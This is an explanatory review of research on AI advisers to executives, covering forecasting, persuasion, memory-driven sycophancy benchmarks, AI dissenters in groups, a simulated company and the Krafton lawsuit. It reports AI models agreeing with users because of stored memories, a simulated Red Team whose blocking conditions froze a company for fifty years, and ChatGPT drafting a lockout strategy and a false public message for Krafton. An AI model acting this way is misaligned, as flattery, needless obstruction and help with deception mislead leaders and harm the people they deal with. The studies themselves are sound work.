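More recent evidence on forecasting is much more favourable to AI. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models and people to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Every project was still collecting money, so the results could not have been in any model's training data. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, which the researchers turned into a ranking.

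The study scored forecasts by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the real one and about 0 when the two are unrelated. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74 and put about 79% of pairs in the right order. Three investors with MBAs scored 0.04, 0.36 and 0.45, and the pooled ranking of 346 managers scored 0.19. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's scored 0.67, worse than Gemini alone.

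The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.35 and 0.34, below two of the three investors. Both were among the leading models when the researchers chose them, so a leader who picked a model on its general reputation could easily have picked one of these. Thirty projects are too few to reliably rank models whose scores are close. Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the best in a second test on 26 other projects, without human participants, though their scores were slightly lower than in the first test.

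People also did better when judged by how much money their top five picks raised. Investors care less about the order of the failures than about finding the few big successes, and these projects raised between $10 and $481,926. The top five in the managers' pooled ranking raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best of the three investors and 18.9% for a random choice. Twelve forecasters exceeded 83%, and the managers' pooled ranking was the only human one among them.

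This is consistent with the Nvidia result. In the Kickstarter study, the models worked alone and ranked projects whose pages contained most of the relevant information. The price of a widely traded share like Nvidia's already reflects what other investors know, so a chart gives a forecaster very little to work with. Executives in the Nvidia experiment also chose how far to trust ChatGPT, and they may have trusted it most when it was wrong.

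An AI chief of staff's forecasts would resemble the Kickstarter task when it screens a hundred proposals in the same format, but much less when the question is whether to buy a competitor. Csaszar and colleagues limit their practical advice to early screening, where success depends mainly on the market and not on how well the company carries out the plan. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), an essay for a special issue of a strategy journal, separates the strategic tasks AI can perform from the discretion an organisation should give it, which also depends on whether anyone can verify the results. Kickstarter results arrive within weeks, but a company may wait years to find out whether an acquisition was a mistake.

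### Advice in real businesses

Simulations and forecasts don't show what people do with advice. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya for five months. A randomly chosen group could ask a GPT-4 adviser for help over WhatsApp, while the rest received a standard business guide.

On average, the AI adviser had no measurable effect on revenue and profit, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while those whose businesses were struggling did about 8% worse. Judging by their messages, the struggling owners appear to have asked about harder problems. The trial used a model that is now several generations old, and a shopkeeper with no staff is in a very different position from a chief executive. But the trial measured actual earnings, which none of the simulations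 could do. It also suggests that bad advice may do the most harm to the leaders who most need advice.

Good advice also takes time to absorb. In an experiment by Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim, summarised by the Academy of Management, managers under time pressure considered more factors when they used AI, but their foresight didn't improve. They also felt more overloaded and less committed to the decision as their own. A chief executive reading a briefing on the way to a meeting is under the same kind of pressure, and may find the two or three facts that would change her decision more useful than a complete analysis.

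### Persuasion and over-reliance

Current models are hard to ignore, which increases the harm they can do as advisers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

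The donations matter because they show that AI can change what people do as well as the opinions they report. It is less certain that the finding applies in a boardroom. A chief executive usually knows more about her company than a member of the public knows about a charity, and she has colleagues who can object. But she may consult the same AI adviser every day, and it can use the company's own records to make its case. If its memory also biases it towards her opinions, it may persuade her most easily of things she already wanted to believe.

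A model's argument for a wrong market forecast can be as persuasive as its argument for a correct one. The leader then has to judge the advice on other grounds, such as the evidence it cites or how often the model's earlier forecasts came true.

The design of the system can make over-reliance more or less likely. In an experiment by Camuffo and colleagues, described by Csaszar and colleagues, the type of AI assistant affected whether people examined its advice critically or handed the decision over. An AI chief of staff could, for instance, ask for the leader's own forecast and reasons before giving its recommendation. Otherwise, she may not notice that she has changed her mind. The Nvidia experiment also asked for people's forecasts first, which is how the researchers could tell that ChatGPT had made the forecasts worse.

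A leader can ask one or two colleagues for their views before they see the AI's answer. If they have all read the same briefing, their agreement gives her very little extra reason to trust it.

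## Why can a longer memory make the adviser more agreeable?

A leader's past remarks can affect an AI chief of staff's advice long after she has forgotten them. If she said last month that a merger was right and today asks for a briefing on the other company, a system with memory may have her opinion in its context window along with the accounts. Language models tend to agree with opinions in their context.

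Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval, such as calling the merger sound despite good reasons to doubt it. Perspective sycophancy is adopting the user's point of view, which an agent can do without praising anything. For instance, it might describe the merger's job cuts only as savings because the leader always does. This is probably harder for her to notice than open approval, since the briefing reads like a neutral account.

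Agreement is appropriate when the leader is right, but it is hard to tell whether the agent agrees because of the evidence or because of what it remembers about her.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Most research on this subject uses invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied real ones. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked the researchers' chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each.

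The researchers then gave five models ten descriptions of personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the descriptions from posts on an online forum whose members had judged the writer at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a short summary of the student's views, preferences and history, called a memory profile.

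| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The paper reports the changes as percentages, but it calculates them as percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45% increase with a memory profile therefore means a rise from 30% to roughly 75%, rather than to about 44%.

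The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, but the chat histories did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction increased agreement more than the information about the user did. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 for Llama 4 Scout. For these models, a long context seems to encourage agreement whatever it contains.

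To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies on ten US political topics. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding the chat history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it could not infer them at all. An AI chief of staff that reads a leader's mail and speeches should be able to infer her views easily. The researchers did not test memory profiles in this part of the study.

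### Training and stored opinions

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. Developers ask raters to compare two replies and then train the model to produce the kind they prefer, so the model learns to express approval if raters prefer replies that do.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three public collections of such comparisons and found only weak support for this explanation. In the collection with the largest effect, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The rest were ties. In another, the difference was only 1.5 points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, but voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when a user made an invalid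 claim about a moral or personal matter.

The researchers did not train a model on these comparisons, so they can't rule out that training amplifies a small preference. They did find some amplification in another kind of training, in which a language model grades replies against written criteria. One set of criteria, meant to promote social harmony, rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained a small model with criteria that emphasised the value, and again with criteria that favoured its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first and 36.9% with the second. But they had picked values they expected to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

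Stored information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which invented users made doubtful claims. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile doesn't explain the rise. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding separated the profile from the message, the profile added only 3.9 points.

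A rise of 7 points is far smaller than the 45-point rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the student experiment. The studies used different questions and scoring, and Jain and colleagues told the models to personalise their replies. The choice of model clearly matters in both studies.

### One remark about a merger

Suppose a chief executive tells her AI chief of staff, "I think the merger is right." The agent replies that the other company gets a quarter of its sales from one customer, whose contract ends next year. She has to leave for a meeting, and the conversation stops there.

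The memory software then decides what to keep. It may save nothing, or it may save one of these entries.

| Memory entry | What the entry has lost |
|---|---|
| On 3 March the chief executive said she thought the merger was right. The agent warned that the largest customer might leave. | Very little |
| The chief executive believes the merger is right. | The date and the warning |
| The company is pursuing the merger. | The date, the warning and the fact that this was one person's opinion |

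In April she asks for a briefing on the other company's finances and doesn't mention her own view. If the agent's context records that the company is pursuing the merger, the briefing may focus on how to combine the two businesses and give the customer's contract half a sentence. She could easily take the briefing as independent support for the merger, although the agent got the idea from her.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this, running 16 models in two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user makes a doubtful claim during a first conversation. The researchers then erase the conversation, keep any notes the agent wrote, and ask three neutral questions in a new one. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right, and the agent noted this as the user's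 preferred method. When the user later asked for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent wrote one telling them to catalogue every item.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as a fact. In 25%, the note left out whose claim it was. The agent's later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and 35.6% where it hadn't. The 35.6% is well above zero because a model can reach the same view without memory.

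The agents chose what to save, so some of this gap may exist because a model that finds a claim convincing is more likely to both save and repeat it. The gap shrinks only slightly, from 32.5 to 28.4 points, when Mao and colleagues compare runs of the same task.

Newer models did much better. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6 Sol. But saving a claim still increased how often the newest models from four developers relied on it, from 16.8% of runs to 40.8%.

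How the user phrased a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions and 57% of the same claims phrased as procedures for future work. For OpenClaw, the figures were 7% and 77%. These programs would probably not have saved "I think the merger is right", but they might well have saved "From now on, plan on the basis that the merger goes ahead." An AI chief of staff that keeps meeting transcripts may have the first remark on file anyway.

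### When the memory keeps the opinion and drops the objection

In the merger example, the most damaging loss is the agent's own warning about the customer. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, found that memory systems often lose corrections in this way (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026).

The experiment used questions about science, medicine and morality that have accepted answers. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user holds a mistaken view and an assistant gently corrects it. The model under test then answered the question with access to either the full conversation or the memories that a commercial system had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

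| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Other models showed the same pattern on the moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and in 40.2% with Mem0. A merger decision is probably more like the moral questions than the scientific ones, because the model has to weigh considerations rather than recall a fact.

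The researchers also varied whether the assistant had supported or challenged the user's mistaken moral view in the earlier conversation. With Mem0, this made little difference, as the models switched in 43.7% of cases after support and 42.1% after a challenge. With Zep, which keeps more of what the assistant said, a challenge reduced switching from 24.8% to 15.7%. What the user said mattered far more, and the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake during the conversation.

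Labelling a text as memory also made the models switch more often. They switched in 12.6% of cases when Bensal and colleagues gave them the plain text of the moral conversations, and in 21.4% when the same text was presented as stored memories. The user's view apparently had more influence on the models when it was labelled as memory.

Memories of correct views were just as influential. On moral questions that a model had first answered wrongly, a correct view stored by Mem0 led it to the right answer 86.7% of the time. The same system can therefore help a leader or reinforce their errors, depending on how well informed they are.

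### The same questions with and without memory

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without memory on factual questions, after conversations in which the user had mentioned a related belief or preference. For example, a user might say she was taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer the user's remark suggested in 18.7% of cases. Across seven memory systems, that share rose to between 32% and 42.7%, and the model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to between 56.3% and 63.4%.

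Giving the model the full conversation was no better than using the best memory systems, at 32.7%. By contrast, GPT-5.2 rarely changed its answer after reading a full conversation, probably because the assistant in those conversations had corrected the user. A full record protects a leader from her own mistaken remark only if it also includes someone's objection to that remark.

In another part of the test, a user's preference conflicted with verified evidence. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both the preference and the evidence in every case, yet Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered only 25.9% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also using A-Mem, answered 82.6% correctly. A company that connects a weak model to excellent records may still get advice that follows the leader's preferences.

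*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. Across 18 models, the median rate of sycophancy was 97.8%, and the lowest was 59%, for GPT-5.2. Failures fell substantially when the researchers switched the memories off, which is good evidence that memory contributed. However, the researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was sycophantic, so the 97.8% figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary briefing goes wrong.

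None of these studies tested executives or company records. Records could make an AI chief of staff less sycophantic by supplying facts that contradict the leader. They could also make it more sycophantic, because staff repeat a leader's opinions in their own memos, and the AI may then find what looks like wide support for those opinions. A company can test its own system by asking it the same questions with memory on and off.

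### Remedies and their costs

Several of the studies tried to reduce the problem. The first three rows of this table are from Bensal and colleagues' moral questions, with Mem0 as the starting point. Strict retrieval is from Pulipaka and colleagues, and the instruction not to save claims is from Mao and colleagues' test of MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent. The failure rates are comparable only within a study.

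| Remedy | Failure rate before and after | Effect on useful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 41.0% to 26.5% | Recall accuracy fell from 73.6% to 72.6% |
| Extract memories from the assistant's replies too | 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall accuracy rose to 75.2% |
| Store summaries of conversations in place of extracted memories | 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall accuracy rose to 75.7% |
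| Retrieve only memories that closely match the question | 88% to 14% | Failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
| Firmly tell the agent not to save the user's claims | 35.3% to 29.3% | Not measured |

Strict retrieval reduces sycophancy mainly by discarding nearly all the memories, so a leader who chose it might as well switch memory off. Having a second model select the relevant memories kept more of them but barely reduced sycophancy.

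Summaries look best, but Bensal and colleagues don't recommend them as a finished solution. Their version had no way to update an old summary when new information arrived, so contradictions would build up over time, and an organisation that often revises its decisions would soon encounter them. When the assistant's replies were included, the software also tended to record the user's mistake and the assistant's correction as a single, confused opinion belonging to the user.

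General warnings can make an agent too cautious about using memory. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its results on conflicts between memory and evidence improved by 31.6% when it had the full conversation. But its results fell by 13% to 21% on tasks where it should have used the person's preferences. A more specific instruction may work better. In PersistBench, a prompt that told models to sort memories by relevance and never treat a user's beliefs as facts achieved the best balance.

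A leader who asks the agent whether it is sure may get a worse answer. When Xiang and colleagues tested this question, average results fell by between 9.9% and 27.7%, depending on the memory system. The question seems to have made the models rely more on stored memories. A different approach is to assign an agent to argue the opposite case.

Jain and colleagues suggest showing users which memories contributed to each reply and letting them turn personalisation down for particular tasks. They haven't tested either idea, but both would suit a leader who wants the agent to remember her preferred briefing format and ignore her opinion of a merger.

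A leader who changes her mind should say so before the conversation ends. Retracting a claim worked well in Bensal and colleagues' test, where the user did it before the system extracted any memories. In Mao and colleagues' test, the agent had already had the chance to write its notes, and a retraction in conversation reduced Hermes-Agent's failures on related questions only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note reduced them to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified reduced them to 27.8%. The leader may also want to check the memory itself, because about three quarters of the saved claims remained after two requests to correct or delete a note.

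## Can it be relied on to challenge the organisation's narrative?

An organisation's narrative is the account its leaders give of what is happening and why their course is right, such as "We are losing small customers because we have chosen to concentrate on large ones." The account may be true, but people whose careers depend on the leader have a reason to repeat it even if it isn't. Part of the appeal of an AI chief of staff is the hope that it won't simply repeat the narrative. On present evidence, it can help a leader find documents that contradict the narrative. There is much less reason to expect it to keep disagreeing when she pushes back, or its objections to change a group's mind.

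### The argument for relying on it

Supporters expect the program to tell the leader what her staff will not. They reason that it has read everything, so it can find where the official account fails, and that it has no career to protect.

The program has read, at most, what people wrote down and the search software found, and that record tends to favour decisions already taken.

An AI chief of staff has no career to protect, which is an advantage because fear of the boss keeps many objections out of meetings. But other people's interests can still influence it. Its vendor wants the company to renew the contract, the company may have told it to keep briefings positive, and the leader can change its settings. It also has nothing to lose by objecting, which makes its objections less convincing. When a head of quality risks her bonus to oppose a product launch, her colleagues can tell that she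 means it.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true, because fear is only one reason to agree with someone. Language models agree because their memory contains a leader's opinion or because they are instructed to personalise the reply.

The argument is more convincing when limited to finding contradictions in the organisation's own documents. Suppose the company that says it chose to lose its small customers has an exit survey in which most of them blame outages. Marketing has the survey, the engineers have the outage reports, and the board has the strategy paper. Nobody has time to read all three, but an agent can search them in minutes and put the conflicting passages side by side. Coinbase's chief executive reportedly uses his company's internal model to find disagreements he hasn't heard about. The leader can check what the program finds by opening the documents,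 so it doesn't matter whether the program "believes" anything.

An AI chief of staff can find a contradiction only when both sides of it are in writing, and even the best model in MMEnterprise-Bench got many questions about conflicting sources wrong. A leader should treat a reported contradiction as worth investigating, but shouldn't assume there are none because the AI didn't find any.

### Devil's advocates and people who mean it

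A devil's advocate is a person or program assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they believe. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view. Psychologists compared the two long before language models existed.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared groups that faced a genuine dissenter with groups in which someone had been assigned to argue the same position. Some of these devil's advocates were known to agree with the position, some were known to disagree with it, and the others' opinions were unknown. Genuine dissenters stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate. Even advocates known to believe what they argued were less effective, which suggests that people discount an argument once they know someone has been told to make it.

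Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all the members had individually preferred the same option, while in others they were split. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The researchers examined whether the groups sought out information that supported their preferred option and avoided information that didn't. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

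Dissent can help even when the dissenter is wrong. In a later experiment (*Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, 2006), Schulz-Hardt and other colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only some of the information, and the best candidate stood out only if they pooled it. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement chose the best one much more often, even if no member had initially preferred that candidate, because they discussed the information more thoroughly.

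A program told to disagree is a devil's advocate, and everyone in the room knows it. Using a program does spare a person the role, which can leave them disliked or isolated for constantly objecting. A leader could bring the program somewhat closer to authentic dissent by giving it the evidence without her own opinion, asking for a recommendation, and only then comparing that recommendation with her view. That would resemble the split groups, whose members had made up their minds before they met. The recommendation might still not persuade anyone, since the leader's colleagues may not believe a program can hold a view.

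### AI dissenters in experiments

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested whether an argumentative agent is better than good written guidance. Forty-five design students redesigned a local government website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed its work unaided. A second read written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected. The third used an agent, built on GPT-4.1, that posted two rounds of four objections, each from the point of view of someone with a stake in the website. Students in this group could discard irrelevant objections and choose where they wanted to be challenged further.

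Students who read the written steps and students who used the agent both reconsidered their designs more, and improved more of their existing ideas, than those who only reviewed their work. Much of the benefit therefore came from the questions, which a leader could put on a single sheet of paper. The agent raised more conflicting points of view than the written steps did, and the students who used it produced and discarded more ideas. But the students had no boss to contradict, and they worked alone on a task without a correct answer.

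Han and Martelaro also describe an earlier experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which an AI devil's advocate joined teams predicting risks. Those tasks had answers the researchers could check, and the agent improved decisions under some conditions.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a leadership meeting, reported in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They randomly divided 96 people in South Korea, with an average age of 27, into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups met in an anonymous text chat that showed each writer's rank. In one task they chose an employee to promote to team leader, and in the other a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the bold one. Juniors also believed that part of their pay depended on the seniors' opinion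 of them, although everyone received the same amount.

Each group did one task without AI and one with an agent built on GPT-4o, which posted after every eight messages. In half the groups, the agent summarised the majority's opinion and questioned it gently. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to protect juniors, because nobody could tell whether an objection came from the junior or from the agent.

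The final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. That figure combines the tasks with and without AI, so it can't show how much difference the agent made, but Lee and colleagues say the agent's own objections left decisions largely unchanged. The juniors' experience did change. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7 and how much they typed. Psychological safety here means feeling able to disagree without suffering for it.

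| Juniors' average | No AI | Agent raises its own objections | Agent also relays the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the agent raised only its own objections, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, but did not feel safer. One participant said that with the agent disagreeing too, they no longer felt like the only one who stood out. When the agent relayed the juniors' views, their sense of safety and their satisfaction fell sharply. The interviews suggest that this was because seniors brushed the agent's messages aside, and juniors who knew that the ignored message was their own took this as a rejection. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Seniors' ratings barely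 changed in any condition.

Lee and colleagues claim in their abstract that relaying increased juniors' participation, but the evidence for this is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They wrote more text, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same team on 48 people, probably covers half of the later study's groups. The juniors' safety score with the agent has the same average and spread in both papers, so the earlier report is probably not independent support. If the groups do overlap, the table understates the harm from relaying. In the earlier report, those juniors' safety averaged 3.67 without AI. For all 24 juniors to average 4.25, the 12 who later used the private channel must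 have averaged about 4.83, so their safety fell by about 1.7 points rather than the 1.1 the table implies.

With only 12 juniors in each AI condition, these averages are uncertain. The participants were strangers in a 20-minute chat, with a small bonus at stake rather than a job. The tasks also had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether following the junior would have led to better decisions. A newer model might raise better objections than GPT-4o did. That could help, because the senior who ignored the agent also complained that its questions seemed unconnected to the discussion. But another participant said the agent's words carried less weight because it wasn't a person, and better arguments may not change that.

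An AI chief of staff that reads staff messages could easily reduce an engineer's objection to "some concerns exist about the launch" when it reports to the leader. If she dismisses this, the engineer may conclude that speaking up is pointless, even though nobody answered his actual objection.

### Fifty simulated years of objections

Giving the dissenter real power creates a different problem. *Frontier Autolab* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a simulation in which language models, playing 16 roles, ran an invented company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, three departments proposed strategies, a Red Team had to attack every proposal, and the chief executive decided. A judge, played by the same model, then scored the decision. For the six periods up to 2020, it compared the decision with what had happened in the technology industry. The judge also wrote lessons into a permanent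 "Playbook", and every later proposal had to cite or argue against one of them.

Ghosh ran the simulation four times in September 2026, once with Claude Opus 5.5 and three times with Luna 6. In the fourth run, the Red Team kept its own continuous memory of the discussion. It set numerical conditions for abandoning each project, such as stopping if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed that a problem kept recurring. The board adopted them all. The company then spent fifty simulated years running small manual trials and never built a product.

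It also received the highest average score of the four, 66 out of 100, for the periods judged against history. The scoring rewarded caution and penalised any sign that the company had used knowledge of the future. A company that attempts little gives few such signs, and the scoring did not cover what the company had missed. Ghosh calls this a "caution attractor", a stable state in which inaction looks like prudence.

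The Playbook may have helped keep the company there. All fifteen of its lessons were about how to test an idea, such as measuring a baseline first or finding a second paying customer. None named a technology or described a market. Departments had to build their proposals on these lessons, so they proposed more tests, and the judge praised them for consistency. In the other three runs, the lessons were largely about markets, buyers and technology, and the company reinvented itself at all eight transitions between periods, compared with three in this run. So a company can have a fierce internal critic and still never question its narrative, if the critic and the people it criticises start from the same stored assumptions.

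Stored lessons can be revised. In the first run, an early lesson was to be suspicious of comfortable options. When some of the comfortable options the company had rejected became large businesses, the judge softened the lesson. An AI chief of staff that stores lessons from past decisions needs similar corrections, and someone has to decide when the evidence justifies one.

The simulation also shows how an organisation can drop a good idea without anyone suppressing it. In the first run, a department suggested in 1996 that a search service could rank pages by what people clicked on. The board kept the idea as a research project and dropped it two years later, preferring a business closer to the one it already had. In all 24 periods scored against history across the four runs, the judge rated the company higher at recognising the next big change than at choosing what to build, by an average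 of 1.9 points out of 10.

These results are suggestive at best. One researcher did only four runs, and the later ones probably had access to the records of the first. The fourth run differed from the others in its Red Team, its Playbook and the way its roles shared information, so it is impossible to tell which of these differences froze the company. Every run had some form of Red Team. The models also knew how the technology industry had developed, so it is hard to credit them with foresight.

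Ghosh reports that in the first run, objections recorded at board meetings turned out to be right in every period from 1990 to 2032. But he didn't count the objections that were wrong. Suppose a Red Team opposes all ten of a board's decisions and two go badly. It can claim to have predicted both failures, but it was wrong about the other eight decisions, and a board that always listened to it would have dropped those too.

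### What Krafton's chief executive did with a warning

The best-documented case of a leader receiving an unwelcome answer from AI is in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), a Delaware Court of Chancery judgment that draws on messages and testimony.

In 2021 the South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*, for $500 million. It also promised to pay $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to a limit of $250 million, so a bestseller could cost Krafton more than it brought in. The contract left the studio's two founders and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct such as deliberate dishonesty.

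By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an early version of *Subnautica 2*. Krafton's finance team forecast an extra payment of $191.8 million, about twice what the company now thought the studio was worth. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase of the studio and feared looking like a "pushover". Krafton's official position became that the game wasn't ready.

Several people inside Krafton doubted this. Its creative director thought it was better to go ahead with the early release that year. An employee who worked with the studio told a colleague he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay. Maria Park, the head of corporate development, told Kim the game was not in such bad shape. On 2 June she warned him that dismissing the managers, even for misconduct, probably wouldn't cancel the payment and could expose Krafton to a lawsuit and damage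 its reputation.

Kim then asked ChatGPT. Its first answer apparently matched Park's view, because Kim complained to her that the chatbot was starting to say the payment would be difficult to cancel. That message is the only record of the answer. Kim had deleted the conversation, and he admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs.

Kim didn't drop the idea. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up an internal task force, Project X, to negotiate a settlement of the payment or take over the studio. He also asked the chatbot what to do if the negotiations failed. It had earlier contradicted what he wanted to believe, but now it produced a strategy that included locking the studio out of the online shop where it would publish the game and preparing legal arguments. It also wrote the company's narrative for him, advising Krafton to tell the public repeatedly that its priority was quality and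 the trust of fans.

Krafton followed most of this advice over the next month. In a message on the studio's websites, it falsely told fans that the founders were considering an invitation to return and lead the game. Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft the message. Krafton also took control of the publishing account, and on 1 July it dismissed Gill and both founders, giving the supposedly premature release as its only reason. During the lawsuit it abandoned that reason and accused them of neglecting their jobs and downloading company data.

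In March 2026 Vice Chancellor Will ruled that Krafton had broken the contract by dismissing the three managers without valid cause and seizing control of the studio. The court found that the new justifications were pretexts. Krafton had long known about and accepted the founders' reduced roles, and all three had downloaded the data to protect the studio's work and later returned it. The court reinstated Gill and gave the studio 258 more days to earn the extra payment, but it didn't restore the founders to their posts and left damages for later. The parties settled that summer, and Gill stepped down again as part of the agreement, according to Wilson's *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*.

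The ruling concerns a breach of contract, and the court used the ChatGPT conversations as evidence of what Krafton intended. It didn't rule that consulting a chatbot was improper. ChatGPT also wasn't acting as an AI chief of staff, since nothing in the judgment suggests that it had access to Krafton's files.

A system with that access could have found the creative director's opinion and the employee's suspicion, and compared them with the claim that the game wasn't ready. This probably wouldn't have helped, because Kim had already heard the main objections from Park, who knew the studio and gave her reasons. The chatbot confirmed those objections, but when Kim stopped asking whether he could avoid the payment and asked what to do next, it helped him. Any adviser who gives a warning may then be asked how to proceed anyway. A human aide can refuse, tell the board or resign, whereas a chatbot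 usually answers unless its developer has trained it to refuse.

### Failures and remedies

The most basic weakness is that people can ignore a program's objection without penalty. The seniors in the Korean experiment suffered no consequences when they ignored the agent, and neither did Kim when he set aside the chatbot's first answer. Lee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, requiring groups to respond before they close a decision, with a short reply from each member, a new rating of the options or a checklist. People could satisfy such a rule with "noted", so they should at least have to say what evidence would change the decision. The fourth run of Frontier Autolab is a warning against going further and letting the program block a decision. Ghosh recommends judging a critic by the harm from inaction as well as from mistakes, but has not tested that either.

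A model asked to find contradictions may also invent them. One report might list a company's headcount as 400 and another as 460 because only the second includes contractors. If an agent presents this as evidence that managers are hiding costs, the leader may confront someone who has done nothing wrong. After a few such episodes, she will start ignoring real contradictions too. The agent should quote both passages with their dates and authors, state what would reconcile them, and be allowed to report that it found nothing. Someone should then ask both authors before anyone raises the claim in a meeting. Han and Martelaro used a different safeguard, letting their students discard objections that seemed irrelevant, but a leader can also use it to discard objections she dislikes. Neither their experiment nor Lee and colleagues' tested whether quoting the sources reduces false alarms.

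When the agent briefs only the leader, nobody else knows what she disregarded. She can rephrase the question until she gets an answer she likes, or delete the conversation. Sending the objection to a second person, such as the finance chief or a board member, at the same time makes this harder, but the existing evidence suggests it isn't enough. Lee and colleagues' agent posted its objections where the whole group could see them, and the group still mostly sided with the senior members. Park knew what ChatGPT had told Kim, but she worked for him. The second reader needs the authority to delay the decision, and the experiments didn't include that arrangement.

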